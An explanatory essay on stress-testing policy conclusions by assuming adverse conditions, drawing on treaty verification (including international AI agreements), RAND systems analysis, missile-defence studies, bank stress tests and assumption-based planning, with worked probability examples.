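# Stress-testing policy conclusions by assuming adverse technical and political conditions

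## What does it mean to test a policy conclusion against bad assumptions?

Governments often act on advice that, for example, a defence will stop an attack or inspectors will notice if a country breaks a treaty. Such advice rests on assumptions about how well equipment works and how other people will behave, and some of them may be optimistic. An analyst can test how much the conclusion depends on the optimistic assumptions by replacing them with pessimistic ones and working out the answer again. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had written down a version of this method by 1957. The method has long been used in arguments about weapons and treaties, and in 2025 a group based at Oxford applied it to international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI).

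Suppose two rival states, A and B, sign a treaty that bans both from taking plutonium out of storage to make weapons. A declares a hundred sealed canisters, and once a year inspectors from B test the contents of twenty chosen at random. B's government tells its parliament that the treaty is checkable. A sceptic asks whether it would still be checkable if A were good at cheating, the instruments were poor, and the two governments were barely speaking. The government may have good answers, but "checkable" means little until somebody specifies which of these conditions the inspections must work under and how often they must succeed.

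The government's statement is a *feasibility conclusion*, a claim that something can be done under stated conditions. The sceptic's complaint is that nobody stated the conditions here. The claim's *assumption set* is everything it takes for granted, favourable or unfavourable. A *conservative assumption* is one the analyst deliberately chooses to make the conclusion harder to reach. For B's government that means assuming clever cheats and bad instruments, but for a critic who wants to show that no inspection could ever work, it means assuming clumsy cheats and good instruments.

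### The vocabulary of checking

Verification includes both checking that a child has brushed its teeth and checking that a nuclear-armed enemy is keeping an agreement, as Harack (2026) uses the word in *AI Verification*. The Oxford study by Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), *Verification for International AI Governance*, defines it as any process by which the parties to an agreement can assess each other's compliance. *Verification*, a 1985 book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), uses a narrower definition that excludes espionage. The wider definition is more practical, since SIPRI concedes that spying and verification help each other and that the line between them matters much less in practice than in law.

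The state that tries to show it is complying is the *Prover*, and the state or body that checks is the *Verifier*. Both terms come from computer security. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that the Prover may falsely claim to comply. In the canister treaty, A is the Prover and B is the Verifier. If B also has canisters to declare, each state is both Prover and Verifier.

Some checking needs no help from the Prover. Diplomats use the term *national technical means* for the satellites, sensors and other methods that one state uses to watch another from outside. Most of the arms control treaties that SIPRI counted as recent in 1985 barred the parties from interfering with this equipment or deliberately hiding things from it. But satellites cannot see inside a canister, so B needs A to give it access.

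*Detection probability* is the chance that the Verifier notices a violation of a given kind. The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, whose inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material, builds it from two parts: the chance of picking a doctored item, and the chance of recognising it once picked. Suppose A has emptied five of its hundred canisters and filled them with dummies. The chance that a random twenty include at least one dummy is

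$$1 - \binom{95}{20} \Big/ \binom{100}{20} \approx 0.68$$

and that is also the detection probability if the instruments never miss. If they miss half the dummies they meet, it drops to 0.41.

Whether 0.41 is good enough depends on the standard. IAEA inspectors commonly aim for 0.2, 0.5 or 0.9 when they work out how many items to sample, so B's poor instruments would meet only the lowest of these. No verification is absolute, as George Shultz, then US Secretary of State, acknowledged in 1988 when he defended a new missile treaty with the Soviet Union. In testimony that Harack and colleagues quote, he said the treaty's layers of procedures would still be sufficient.

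A *false alarm* is a signal of violation when there has been none. The IAEA generally sets the chance of one at about 1 per cent in its statistical tests of nuclear accounts. An instrument that wrongly flags one honest canister in a hundred will flag at least one in about 18 per cent of twenty-canister inspections, even if A has done nothing wrong. B could catch more dummies by making the instrument more sensitive, but SIPRI describes the trade-off as unavoidable, because a more sensitive system either raises more false alarms or needs more work to weed them out. An analyst who tests a verification scheme therefore has to make pessimistic assumptions about instrument error as well as about cheating.

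### Technical and political conditions

*Technical* conditions include how often an instrument recognises a dummy, the range of a missile and the speed of a computer. *Political* conditions include how many canisters A lets the inspectors open, secrecy, distrust, and each government's readiness to punish a breach or to stay in the treaty.

It is useful to distinguish adverse technical conditions from adverse political ones. If A pleads military secrecy and cuts the inspectors' quota from twenty canisters to five, the detection probability with the poor instruments falls from 0.41 to 0.12. Perfect instruments would raise it only to 0.23. If A had instead agreed to a quota of 26, the probability would have reached one half even with the poor instruments. Once A has cut the quota to five, B would gain more from restoring it to twenty, even with the poor instruments, than from perfecting the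 instruments.

A's plea might be honest, because inspectors who come to a military base to look at nuclear weapons can also learn about the host's weaknesses. This is the *transparency-security tradeoff*, in which information that proves compliance can also expose a state to attack or espionage. Its severity depends on how much the Verifier can see without the state's permission. Harack and colleagues give the naval treaties of the early twentieth century as an extreme case, where nobody thought a state could hide a naval build-up, so the Verifier needed no invitation to look. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten ways of checking on AI partly by whether they need the suspected state's approval or work with little or no access from it.

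Technical and political conditions can never be separated perfectly. SIPRI describes verification as a series of steps, from gathering, processing and analysing data to deciding whether an event is a violation and how much it matters. Professional judgement and politics play a larger part at each step. One example is SALT II, the 1979 US–Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, which forbade either side to modify a missile so that its throw-weight (roughly, the load it can carry) changed by more than 5 per cent. The available methods might detect a change of that size with only about 50 per cent confidence. That limit is technical, but the government must still decide whether to raise such an uncertain suspicion. Even satellite monitoring depends on politics, because a state that rejects its legitimacy and will accept the costs and risks can interfere with it or deceive it.

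Verification, as SIPRI uses the word, doesn't include what a government does after it finds a violation. Harack and colleagues also focus on verification, but they say that agreements need enforcement too and that no one will build the checking systems without political will. So B's government could be right that inspectors would catch A, and the treaty could still collapse because nobody responded.

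### How a bad case differs from a forecast

The figure of 0.12 is one of several detection probabilities calculated for the canister treaty, and it is not a prediction. If B's analysts think the instruments most likely miss one dummy in ten and A most likely honours the quota of twenty, their *best estimate* of the detection probability, still assuming five dummies, is 0.64. A *forecast* would give the probability of an event, such as a one-in-five chance that A cuts the quota within ten years, and anyone could score it afterwards. Scenario planners would describe several futures, such as a thaw in relations or a new cold war, and ask how the treaty fares in each, often without saying which future they expect.

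An analyst who uses conservative assumptions makes a conditional claim: if things are this bad, the conclusion still follows. She can make it while believing that things will turn out a good deal better. Indeed, piling up bad assumptions usually makes the whole set less likely. If poor instruments, a reduced quota and an expert cheat each had one chance in five, and had nothing to do with one another, all of them would come together less than once in a hundred times. (They probably do have something to do with one another, since a government that plans to cheat has a reason to cut the quota.)

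A favourable result still holds even though the assumptions are unlikely. Harack and colleagues defend one of their harsh technical assumptions on the grounds that it makes the problem harder, so their plans should still work if it turns out to be wrong. But the analysis does not support treating a harsh figure as the expected one, as a minister would by telling parliament that inspectors *will* catch only 12 per cent of violations.

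### "It can be done" and "it cannot be done"

Suppose B has an even chance of catching A with poor instruments and a quota of 26. Better instruments or a larger quota would only help, so B has at least that chance in milder cases too. The conclusion that the scheme can work is therefore stronger for having been tested under pessimistic assumptions.

A scheme's failure under pessimistic assumptions doesn't by itself show that the goal is impossible. If the scheme fails, as it does with a quota of five, it may still be possible to check the treaty, because actual conditions may be milder than the analyst assumed or B may find a better scheme. For example, B could keep cameras on the store, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with tamper-proof cameras in many nuclear plants.

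One workable scheme is enough to show that something can be done, but showing that it can't be done requires ruling out every scheme, including those no one has thought of yet. Verifiers face a similar imbalance. Harack and colleagues observe that a state can show it has a capability by using it, but may have to produce a great deal of evidence of different kinds to show that it lacks one.

SIPRI complains that public argument about arms control includes both enthusiasts who say that all is well because satellites can read car licence plates from 200 kilometres up, and "professional fear-mongers" who invent "bizarre evasion scenarios" to defeat every monitoring device. The enthusiasts' test of monitoring is too easy, and the fear-mongers' too hard, to settle whether compliance with a given treaty can be checked.

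Anyone who wants to argue that a project cannot be done has to assume instead that it will get better technology and easier circumstances than is likely, because favourable assumptions are the conservative ones for that argument.

A study group that the American Physical Society, the main professional body of US physicists, convened in 2001 did this with missile defence. It examined whether interceptor rockets could hit a long-range missile in its boost phase, the few minutes while its engines are still burning. *Boost-Phase Defense Against Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles* (Kleppner, Lamb and Mosher, 2004) reports that the group assumed the attacker had only early-1960s missile technology, while the defender could use anything that could begin to be deployed within ten years. In assessing technical feasibility, the group ignored the attacker's possible countermeasures and any trouble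 with reliability or command. It modelled about half a dozen interceptors, including one at the limit of what might be practical, with five times the acceleration of a Minuteman III, an American long-range missile. If the best interceptor anyone could plausibly build fails, lesser ones will too, so modelling it avoids the need to test every scheme.

A solid-fuel missile in the group's model burned for 170 seconds. Even with sensors as good as the best in the laboratory and no time spent on the decision, the defence could not fire until 45 seconds after launch, and it had to hit the missile at least 5 seconds before burnout. That left the interceptor 120 seconds to reach a point typically 400 to 500 kilometres downrange of the launch site, or 90 seconds if commanders took half a minute to assess the threat. Given these time limits, the group concluded that defending all fifty states against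 solid-fuel missiles from North Korea or Iran would not be feasible.

This is good evidence for a "cannot" conclusion, but the timing calculation alone did not establish it. Under the favourable assumptions, a very fast interceptor launched from certain places could have reached a solid-fuel missile flying from North Korea to Boston. The group judged that the difficulties it had left out would eliminate that margin, and it was probably right.

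Slower-burning liquid-fuel missiles gave the defence more time, and Kleppner and colleagues report that a defence against those from North Korea "may be feasible". This is only weakly encouraging because the test was so generous to the defence. According to the Arms Control Association, members of the group told reporters in July 2003 that boost-phase interceptions would test the limits of what is physically, technologically and operationally feasible.

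A later study by the same society made a different sort of claim, that after 70 years and some $350 billion, no American system had been *shown* to be effective against realistic long-range missile threats. Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022) reports that the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency disagreed and pointed to recent successful tests, among other things. Successful tests could answer this claim if they were realistic enough. They would not answer the 2003 finding on solid-fuel missiles unless they involved boost-phase interceptions. A critic of that finding would have to show a mistake in the timing, or a kind of interceptor that even the most generous model had left out.

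## How does an argument from unfavourable assumptions work, step by step?

RAND was teaching the US Air Force to argue from unfavourable assumptions in the 1950s, long before the physicists studied boost-phase missile defence. The method was part of a one-week course on how to use and criticise analysts' studies. In *Techniques of Systems Analysis*, Kahn and Mann (1957) wrote up one afternoon of the course, which worked through a made-up problem about defending a bomber force and ended with advice on persuading an unwilling audience. They call the problem a toy and its numbers hypothetical, so its results are no basis for defending a real airfield. It is still a good way to learn the method, because the steps come with calculations.

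The method relies mainly on the *a fortiori argument*, in which the analyst grants the opponent's assumptions and shows that the conclusion still follows. If it no longer follows, the analyst can use *break-even analysis* to find the value of an assumption at which the conclusion changes. Readers can then judge whether that value is plausible.

### Finding something to recommend

A country keeps its bombers on two airfields and wants as many as possible to survive a surprise attack. It can buy area defences, which go wherever the attackers appear; local defences, which protect one small area; and shelters for the parked aircraft. It already has $30 million worth of each and another $60 million to spend.

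The analyst first has to decide what to recommend. Kahn and Mann considered a small attack (12 planes carrying 8 bombs between them), a medium one (16 planes, 14 bombs) and a large one (24 planes, 16 bombs). For each, they found the best way to divide the whole $150 million. The best division for the small attack would save about 70 per cent of the bombers in that attack, but only 16 per cent in the large one. The best division for the large attack put everything into shelters, which would save 26 per cent in that attack, but only 51 per cent in the small one.

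So they chose a compromise that did tolerably well in all three cases: $30 million for area defences, $30 million for local defences and $90 million for shelters. A country that knew which attack was coming could do only 4 or 5 per cent better against the small and medium attacks, and 12 per cent better against the large one. Since the country already has $30 million of each defence, they recommend spending all the new money on shelters (Plan A).

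Plan A has three rivals. Plan B spends the $60 million on local defences, Plan D spends it on area defences, and Plan C splits it equally between the two. On the analyst's own figures, with the enemy always choosing the tactic that does the most damage, these shares of the bombers survive:

| Plan | Small attack | Medium attack | Large attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (shelters) | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
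| B (local defences) | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| C (half local, half area) | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| D (area defences) | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.08 |

Anyone who believes this table will probably choose Plan A. But the backers of the other plans don't believe it, because they disagree with the analyst about how well the equipment works.

### Granting the rivals their assumptions

Plan B's backers think local defences are 10 per cent more effective than the analyst does. Plan C's backers think this of both local and area defences, and Plan D's backers think it of area defences. All three groups think shelters are 10 per cent less effective than the analyst does, and they say these differences are why they disagree with the analyst.

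Kahn and Mann recommend that the analyst redo the calculation with each rival's figures instead of arguing about radar and concrete, which could go on for months. Four entries are illegible in the scanned memorandum, and the asterisks mark values recalculated from its model.

| Whose assumptions | Small attack | Medium attack | Large attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's backers | B 0.58, A 0.65 | B 0.28, A 0.36 | B 0.07, A 0.21* |
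| C's backers | C 0.67, A 0.66 | C 0.39*, A 0.37 | C 0.09, A 0.22 |
| D's backers | D 0.70, A 0.65 | D 0.34*, A 0.36* | D 0.07, A 0.21 |

Plan B does worse than Plan A in every attack, even on its backers' own figures. Their higher rating of local defences hardly helps Plan B, because they also give a lower rating to the shelters it still uses. They have therefore chosen the wrong plan, even if they are right about every piece of equipment. This is a complete a fortiori argument, and it settles the choice between the plans without resolving any of the technical questions.

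Plan C does slightly better than Plan A in the two lighter attacks, by 0.01 and 0.02, and far worse in the large one. Kahn and Mann treat the lighter attacks as a draw and conclude that C's backers cannot claim any superiority. That seems fair, although Plan C is ahead in two of the three cases.

Plan D has a better case, because it saves 70 per cent of the bombers in the small attack, against 65 per cent for Plan A. Backers who think the heavier attacks too improbable to consider can reasonably stick with it. Kahn and Mann admit this and add, "Possibly we ourselves are wrong." They argue that it is enough to persuade D's backers not to rely on a large attack never happening, even if they still think one unlikely. Plan A would then be a kind of insurance, saving about 7 per cent fewer bombers than Plan D in the small attack (0.65 instead of 0.70) but three times as many in the large one.

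Suppose that only the small and large attacks were possible, and that the government cared only about the average number of bombers saved. On the figures of D's backers, Plan A would be the better choice if the large attack had more than about a one-in-four chance. On the figures of C's backers, the threshold is only about 8 per cent. One in four is a high probability for an attack that Kahn and Mann had deliberately made substantially heavier than they thought reasonable. Their case against Plan D therefore also has to assume that bombers saved in a disaster are worth more than bombers saved in a minor raid. I find it hard to see who would deny this about a force meant to deter attack by being able to strike back, since a surviving 7 per cent may deter nobody. But it is a value judgement, which D's backers could reject while accepting all the arithmetic.

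### Finding the break-even point

Sometimes the rival's plan wins when the analyst accepts all of the rival's figures. She can then work out how much she can concede before the rival's plan wins, argue for more reasonable assumptions, or, preferably, do both.

Kahn and Mann drew a chart to show what D's backers would have to believe for their plan to match Plan A in the large attack, with the effectiveness of area defences along one axis and that of shelters along the other. Plan A spends three times as much on shelters as Plan D, so in their model the two plans perform equally when three times as many bombs land on Plan A's airfields, however good the shelters are. For that to happen, area defences would have to be about 1.9 times as effective as the analyst supposes, but D's backers claimed only 1.1 times.

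That gives the audience a much easier question to answer. An officer who cannot follow the model may still have a well-informed opinion on whether area defences could be nearly twice as good as the analyst says.

The final step is to report which assumptions matter. Kahn and Mann tell the analyst to separate the assumptions she can set pessimistically from those that need a "reasonable" or break-even value. In their example, she can be pessimistic about shelters and generous about local defences. She needs the audience to accept that area defences are not nearly twice as good as she thinks, and that a large attack is worth insuring against. They say an audience that accepts these points must accept the recommendation, though this holds only if the model omits nothing important.

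In *The Analytical Bases of Systems Analysis*, Fisher (1966) similarly writes that finding the best long-range military choice is extremely difficult, but that an analyst can still show how far the results depend on a few key assumptions.

### Unbiased and a fortiori comparisons

Albert Wohlstetter, a RAND colleague whom Kahn and Mann thank for many of their ideas, lectured on the same course. The outline in his *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design* (1958) lists "unbiased and a fortiori comparisons". An a fortiori comparison deliberately treats the options unevenly. Wohlstetter does not define an unbiased comparison, but presumably it treats the options evenly and estimates how much better one of them is.

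His example is a RAND study of where to put air bases. One of its measures counted the enemy targets that bombers would destroy but ignored enemy attacks on the bases. Another counted only the bombers that would survive on the ground. Neither measure is adequate by itself. But if one system wins on a narrow measure, and the missing factors would only increase its lead, it wins a fortiori.

If a comparison leaves out a factor, the omission must put the winning option at a disadvantage. Wohlstetter imagines bombers stored in pieces under concrete in the Antarctic, far beyond the reach of Soviet bombs. They would do very well in a comparison that counted only surviving bombers, because it would leave out the fact that they were useless for attacking anything.

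An a fortiori comparison is also less informative than an unbiased one. The figures from B's backers show Plan A saving an extra 7 per cent of the bombers in the small attack and 14 per cent in the large one. If the analyst's own estimates are right, the true advantages are 8 and 17 per cent. A minister who is only choosing between the plans can ignore the difference, but one who is deciding how much to spend on shelters needs the unbiased estimate.

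Wohlstetter points out that an analyst can often get an a fortiori argument by improving the proposal. Suppose she wants to know whether an airfield would still work after a bombing raid. A long stretch of runway must survive, and aircraft must have a clear path to it. Checking every path over thousands of simulated raids would have been very expensive, but taxiways are cheap. Adding enough of them makes the airfield stronger and means that a surviving stretch of runway will almost always have a clear path to it, so she can leave the check for clear paths out of the model.

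He describes one study that went badly wrong here. The preferred bombing system owed its whole advantage to the cost of defending bases on the ground, but the analysts had made those costs up and put them into a fairly elaborate model. A break-even analysis of the defence costs would have shown readers how much the result depended on them.

Albert Madansky's chapter in RAND's textbook *Systems Analysis and Policy Planning* (edited by Quade and Boucher, 1968) lists the a fortiori argument as one of five ways to treat uncertainty. The others are buying time, buying information, buying flexibility as a hedge, and sensitivity analysis, which means varying the assumptions to see how much the answer changes.

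### What to assume about the enemy

Enemies, unlike equipment, try to outwit their opponents. Kahn and Mann suggest that a rich country, at least, should prepare for an enemy who is "bright, knowledgeable, and malevolent", while staying able to benefit if he is none of these.

A *bright* enemy uses his resources in the way that is best for him, even if the analyst doubts that he is clever enough to do so. In the bomber example, he can send all his planes against one airfield or split them between the two, and the analyst always assumes he picks the better tactic.

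A *knowledgeable* enemy knows any weakness he could have found with reasonable effort, even one the analyst has only just discovered. Kahn and Mann also model a war in which such knowledge matters a great deal. Red strikes first, Blue strikes back, and each side divides a fixed budget between attack and defence. Blue can destroy about 65 per cent of Red's force if Red has to choose first and Blue sees the choice, but only about 50 per cent, with the same equipment and budgets, if Blue has to choose first and Red sees it. To get even 50 per cent, Blue has to follow the *maximin* rule and choose the option whose worst outcome is best.

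A *malevolent* enemy does whatever is worst for the analyst's side, even if it is irrational for him. Kahn and Mann call this assumption "plainly pessimistic" and allow that a planner may prefer to design against a rational enemy, with some insurance against a malevolent one. They have good reason to doubt the assumption, because deterrence depends on the enemy wanting to avoid a war that would ruin both sides. A planner who took malevolence literally would have to give up on deterring the enemy.

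Even under unfavourable assumptions, the enemy's power has limits. Kahn and Mann complain that one analysis in effect let the enemy spend most of his national product on aircraft, while a second had him spend the same money on atomic energy and a third on air defences. Wohlstetter says that if the enemy's resources are unlimited and one's own are not, the result hardly needs calculating. He suggests trying several reasonable limits and then finding the enemy capability at which the strategy fails, which is a break-even analysis.

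He also warns against treating every misfortune as if an enemy had planned it. Unlike the weather, an intelligent opponent will probably look for the weak spot. He places the loss of bases because an ally changes sides between these two cases, but closer to the weather. For such cases he recommends rough judgements of likelihood. He thought the United States would more likely than not lose a few of its hundred-odd bases in the next ten years or so, but was much less likely to lose them all. Planning only for the worst case would be a mistake here, and the worst case is hard even to define, since a planner who assumes that Canada might defect could go on to assume the same of Maine.

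### Political restraints at home

An enemy may also hold back for political reasons, such as fear of unrest or of losing friends. Kahn and Mann leave these restraints out of the first round of analysis and look only at what the enemy can do. Allowing for them later is often very hard, and a plan that relies on them usually gives little confidence of success.

They think it usually matters much more to examine the social and political restraints on one's *own* side. An analyst who forgets these may recommend a plan that looks highly reliable on technical grounds but is unreliable because her own government would never carry it out. Both pieces of advice follow from using conservative assumptions, since the analyst assumes that such restraints will limit her own side but not the enemy.

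In one of Wohlstetter's hypothetical comparisons, an American bomber force based overseas destroys three-quarters of the Soviet strategic force if the United States strikes first. If the Soviet Union strikes first, it destroys three-quarters of the overseas force, and the remainder can retaliate only slightly. A planner who counts on the first result assumes that Washington would be willing to start a nuclear war. Wohlstetter thought the Soviet government had a political advantage in launching a surprise attack, so planners had to allow for the second result.

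Funding is a more ordinary constraint. Since the Second World War, American military budgets had ranged from $13 billion to $50 billion a year, and Kahn and Mann attribute most of the fluctuation to Soviet moves. A defence that needed ten years of steady funding would therefore have depended on a favourable assumption about Congress, even if its designers had made pessimistic assumptions about the enemy.

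## When can a conclusion pass the test and still be wrong?

A defence that needs ten years of steady funding could pass a test against the most dangerous enemy and still never protect anyone if the funding is cut. Before a government relies on the result, it needs to know which other conditions the test covered.

### When one bad case covers the milder ones

Let $x$ be a set of conditions, such as how often the instruments miss a dummy canister and how many canisters the inspectors may open. Let $m(x)$ be the margin by which the plan succeeds under those conditions. If a treaty requires a detection probability of 0.5 and the inspections achieve 0.6, the margin is 0.1. A negative margin means the plan fails.

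The analyst picks one bad set of conditions, $x^*$, and shows that $m(x^*)$ is positive. She can extend that result to milder conditions only if

$$m(x) \ge m(x^*) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in the range considered,}$$

which means that $x^*$ has to be the point where the margin is lowest. The canister treaty with poor instruments and a quota of 26 met this requirement. If the margin is lower somewhere else, the plan may still work there, but the calculation gives no reason to think so.

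Hodges and Pyles (1990), in *Onward Through the Fog*, a RAND report on uncertainty, set three requirements. The policy must win under the tested condition, that condition must be a real boundary on what can happen, and departures from it must favour the policy. Their example is CLOUT, a US Air Force spare parts scheme in which bases would share repair work and managers would choose repairs to get as many aircraft flying as possible. When analysts added more realistic breakdowns and bomb damage to the standard calculation, the number of aircraft expected to be grounded one month into a war doubled. With CLOUT, it fell almost to the original figure. The analysts expected a real war to favour CLOUT even more, because they had modelled breakdowns as more predictable than they really are and given managers fewer ways to adapt than they would probably have.

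Critics replied that wartime conditions might not favour CLOUT at all. Its managers need to know which base has which parts, and an attack could wreck the command and information systems that tell them. More chaos would then make CLOUT more necessary but harder to run. Hodges and Pyles accept that this is a real concern, but they also doubt that analysts can often find a true boundary. Judging from earlier wars, they say, predictions of wartime part failures may be wrong by orders of magnitude, so an analyst who doubles the expected failure rate may still be far from that boundary.

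### When the bad direction reverses

Suppose a treaty covers 1,000 sites and one of them is violating it. Each site has an alarm with a 95 per cent chance of going off if there is a violation and a 5 per cent chance if there isn't. On average the inspectors will get 0.95 true alarms and about 50 false ones (999 × 0.05), so only about one alarm in 54 is real.

A cleverer cheater might halve the signal that the alarm picks up. If the readings follow a bell curve with the same spread at every site, the alarm would then catch this cheater only half the time. The Verifier could get back to 95 per cent by making the alarm more sensitive, but half the honest sites would then set it off, causing about 500 false alarms.

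An engineer worried about clever cheaters will therefore want a sensitive alarm, while a diplomat who expects the treaty to collapse after too many false accusations will want an insensitive one. Each could find that the treaty passes the test under her own worst case, but they would be assuming different alarm settings. No single setting both detects the clever cheater 95 per cent of the time and limits false alarms to 50.

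An analyst can also go wrong in choosing how many cheaters to assume. If the conclusion under test is that governments can believe an alarm, the conservative assumption is that nearly every site complies. Assuming that 100 of the 1,000 sites are in violation sounds much more pessimistic than assuming one, but it makes an alarm more believable. There would be about 95 true alarms and 45 false ones, so an alarm would be right two times in three.

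The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) includes a similar calculation for an imaginary group of 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies. A lie detector set to catch eight of the spies would also fail 1,598 loyal employees. Setting it to raise fewer alarms would reduce that number to 39, but eight spies would pass. The committee assumed a more accurate test than the research supported, so the real trade-off would probably be worse. It concluded that the US Department of Energy should not rely on the polygraph to screen its staff. According to the report, the number of errors of each kind depends on the test's accuracy, the threshold for an alarm, and how common the offence is. A stress test that varies only the accuracy will miss the effects of the threshold and of how common the offence is.

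Doctors who screen for rare diseases often have a more accurate second test for people who test positive on the first. Inspectors could similarly treat an alarm as a reason to visit a site rather than as an accusation. Fifty visits might be tolerable, but 500 would cover half the sites under the treaty.

Assuming a deeper recession in a bank stress test can increase the losses on a bank's loans but also raise the value of its bonds. Each year the US Federal Reserve calculates whether large banks have enough capital to survive a severe recession. *Multiple Scenarios in Stress Testing* (Barr, 2023), a speech by the Fed's then vice chair for supervision, explained that the scenario must include unemployment of at least 10 per cent and steep falls in house prices. In past recessions of this sort, interest rates have usually fallen. That helps a bank that owns many long-term bonds, because they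 gain value when rates fall.

In the spring of 2023, three large American banks failed without a severe recession. One of them, Silicon Valley Bank, had lost heavily on its bonds because the Fed had raised interest rates sharply, a scenario that the Fed's annual stress tests rarely included, according to Axios' *Fed says nation's largest banks can withstand severe economic shock* (2023). The bank had never taken the test because it had only recently grown large enough to qualify, Fortune (2023) reported. Even if it had, the Fed's severe recession scenario would have been a poor test of its main weakness.

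### Gaps between the tested cases

Analysts can also go wrong by checking only the extremes, or by worsening one condition at a time. Suppose B can catch A in two ways, with inspectors and with satellites. While relations are good, the inspectors have a 0.9 chance of catching a crude cheater and the satellites 0.3. When relations become strained, A restricts access and halves the inspectors' chance to 0.45, but B leaves most of its satellites on other work. When relations turn hostile, A expels the inspectors and B points every satellite it has at A, which raises the satellites' chance to 0.8. A skilled cheater cuts each of these chances by a third. If the two methods work independently and the treaty needs a detection probability of 0.5, the margins are:

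| | Good relations | Strained relations | Hostile relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude cheater | +0.43 | +0.12 | +0.30 |
| Skilled cheater | +0.18 | −0.06 | +0.03 |

The failure comes from $1 - (1 - 0.30)(1 - 0.20) = 0.44$, which is 0.06 short.

An analyst who assumed the apparent worst, a skilled cheater and hostile relations, would report a pass. So would an analyst who started with a crude cheater and good relations and made one of them worse while leaving the other alone. The treaty fails only when a skilled cheater acts during a period of strained relations, after A has restricted the inspectors but before B has reacted. (Inspectors who sample canisters have a related problem, since a small theft can be harder to notice than a large one.)

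Something like this happened in 1979 at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Engineers and regulators had studied the break of a huge cooling pipe in great detail and relied on automatic equipment to deal with it, but they had paid much less attention to smaller failures. The accident began with minor faults and developed slowly. The operators had time to step in, which they would not have had after a huge break, and they made the accident far worse by cutting back the emergency cooling.

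American military planners made a similar assumption during the Cold War. They planned for a war in Central Europe that escalated to a nuclear exchange between the superpowers, and presumed that forces able to handle this worst case could handle any other conflict as a "lesser-included" case. Dewar, Isaacson and Leed, in *Assumption-Based Planning and Force XXI*, considered this doubtful even at the time. An army that is ready to stop tank divisions can still be badly prepared to police a city.

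One remedy is to test more combinations. The six in the table are easy to test, but ten conditions with three values each would produce 59,049 combinations, so analysts usually have to pick a few. Barr thought a fairly small number of scenarios might be enough for banks, because banks have a limited number of business models.

Varying the scenarios also makes it harder to design a plan just to pass. *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025) describes how some banks in the late 2010s bought short-term hedges against a deep recession like the one in the Fed's stress test. The hedges cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars, and they were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely. But they would have become prohibitively expensive to maintain as a real recession began, so the banks had raised $m(x^*)$ on paper without becoming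 much safer.

For this reason Barr opposed the Fed's 2025 proposal to publish its models and scenarios in advance for comment. The proposal came after bank associations had sued, partly over the secrecy of the process. Their complaint was reasonable, since the results help determine how much capital each bank must hold. Barr had also acknowledged in 2023 that predictability helps banks plan. He suggested setting capital requirements separately from the stress tests, which would leave supervisors free to change the scenarios.

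### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

The conditions in $x$ are only the ones the analyst thought of. Every other condition keeps its value from her model, which may be favourable. The Fed had tried an extra market shock with higher inflation before Barr's 2023 speech, and the banks generally did better under it than under the usual shock. But the exercise left out unrealised losses from changes in interest rates.

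James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed *assumption-based planning* to find such omissions while helping the US Army plan up to thirty years ahead. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) defines an assumption as important if the organisation would have to change its plans significantly without it, and as vulnerable if a plausible event within the planning period could make it false. Dewar (2002), in *Assumption-based planning*, calls the assumptions a plan depends on *load-bearing*.

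The method has five steps: find the important assumptions, find the vulnerable ones among them, and then define signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions. An army waiting for an attack follows similar steps. Its planners identify the route they expect the enemy to take and other routes he could plausibly use, such as the Ardennes, through which the Germans went round France's Maginot Line. They choose places to watch for signs of a change (*signposts*), try to keep the enemy on the expected route (*shaping actions*), and prepare in case he leaves it anyway (*hedging actions*).

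Unwritten assumptions are the hardest to find. Dewar, Builder and their co-authors advise planners to ask what would make the choices in a plan right. An army that stresses attack over defence presumably assumes that conditions favour attack. A promise to produce excellent soldiers reveals much less, because no army would choose to produce bad ones. In one Army plan, the team found 15 stated assumptions and 8 unstated ones, including that American long-range weapons would be effective.

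In 1995 Major General John Ellerson asked RAND to try the first two steps on Force XXI, the Army's concept for its operations in the early twenty-first century. Because the concept was still incomplete, the team first tried to connect its assumptions about the future with the actions it recommended (Leed, Isaacson and Dewar 1997). They searched the documents for the word "will", which appeared more than 470 times in the main one, and separated statements about the world from statements about what the Army would do. Then they tried to join each assumption to an action with a "therefore". An action with no matching assumption probably rested on an unwritten one. For example, the Army planned better measures to prevent friendly fire, which suggested that somebody expected friend and foe to become harder to tell apart.

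The team listed 51 stated and 21 unwritten assumptions, and the Army sent them to 36 of its planning units. Thirty replied, pointing above all to a weakness in operations other than war, such as peacekeeping. These supposedly lesser operations had different needs from a general war. Reviewers said six of the unwritten assumptions might hold in a general war but not in these operations. Two of the six were that the Army can always force the enemy to fight and that it can replace people with technology.

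The Army already knew it had a problem with these operations, so this part of the exercise mostly organised existing concerns. More revealingly, the reviewers proposed about three dozen further unwritten assumptions, including that the Army would be able to afford Force XXI. RAND had not yet checked whether the concept's developers really relied on these assumptions, but outsiders had quickly suggested more than a trained team had found by reading the documents closely and talking to a principal author.

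Dewar and colleagues, who invented the method, wrote in 1993 that planners cannot know when they have found every important assumption, though repeating the exercise improves their chances. They also admitted that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works, and proposed to judge theirs by whether planners find it useful. Planners' approval is weak evidence that the method works, since they might also like a method that merely reassures them.

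*Red-teaming*, in which a group plays the opponent and attacks the plan, can find other omissions. Kahn and Mann complain that too many studies prepare for one enemy tactic rather than for an enemy who can change tactics. Neither side has much reason to think about a system's subtle weaknesses while it has obvious ones, but fixing the obvious ones forces the enemy to look for the subtle ones. They tell the analyst to ask what the enemy could do to get round her plan, assuming the enemy can do anything that physics, engineering and economics allow.

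A red team studying the 1,000-site treaty might notice that the violator could set off alarms at honest sites until inspectors stopped believing the alarms, without getting any better at hiding. An analyst could make ever more pessimistic assumptions about concealment and never think of this. But a red team looks for things an opponent could do on purpose, so it might never have asked whether the Army could afford Force XXI.

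### What an incomplete test can still settle

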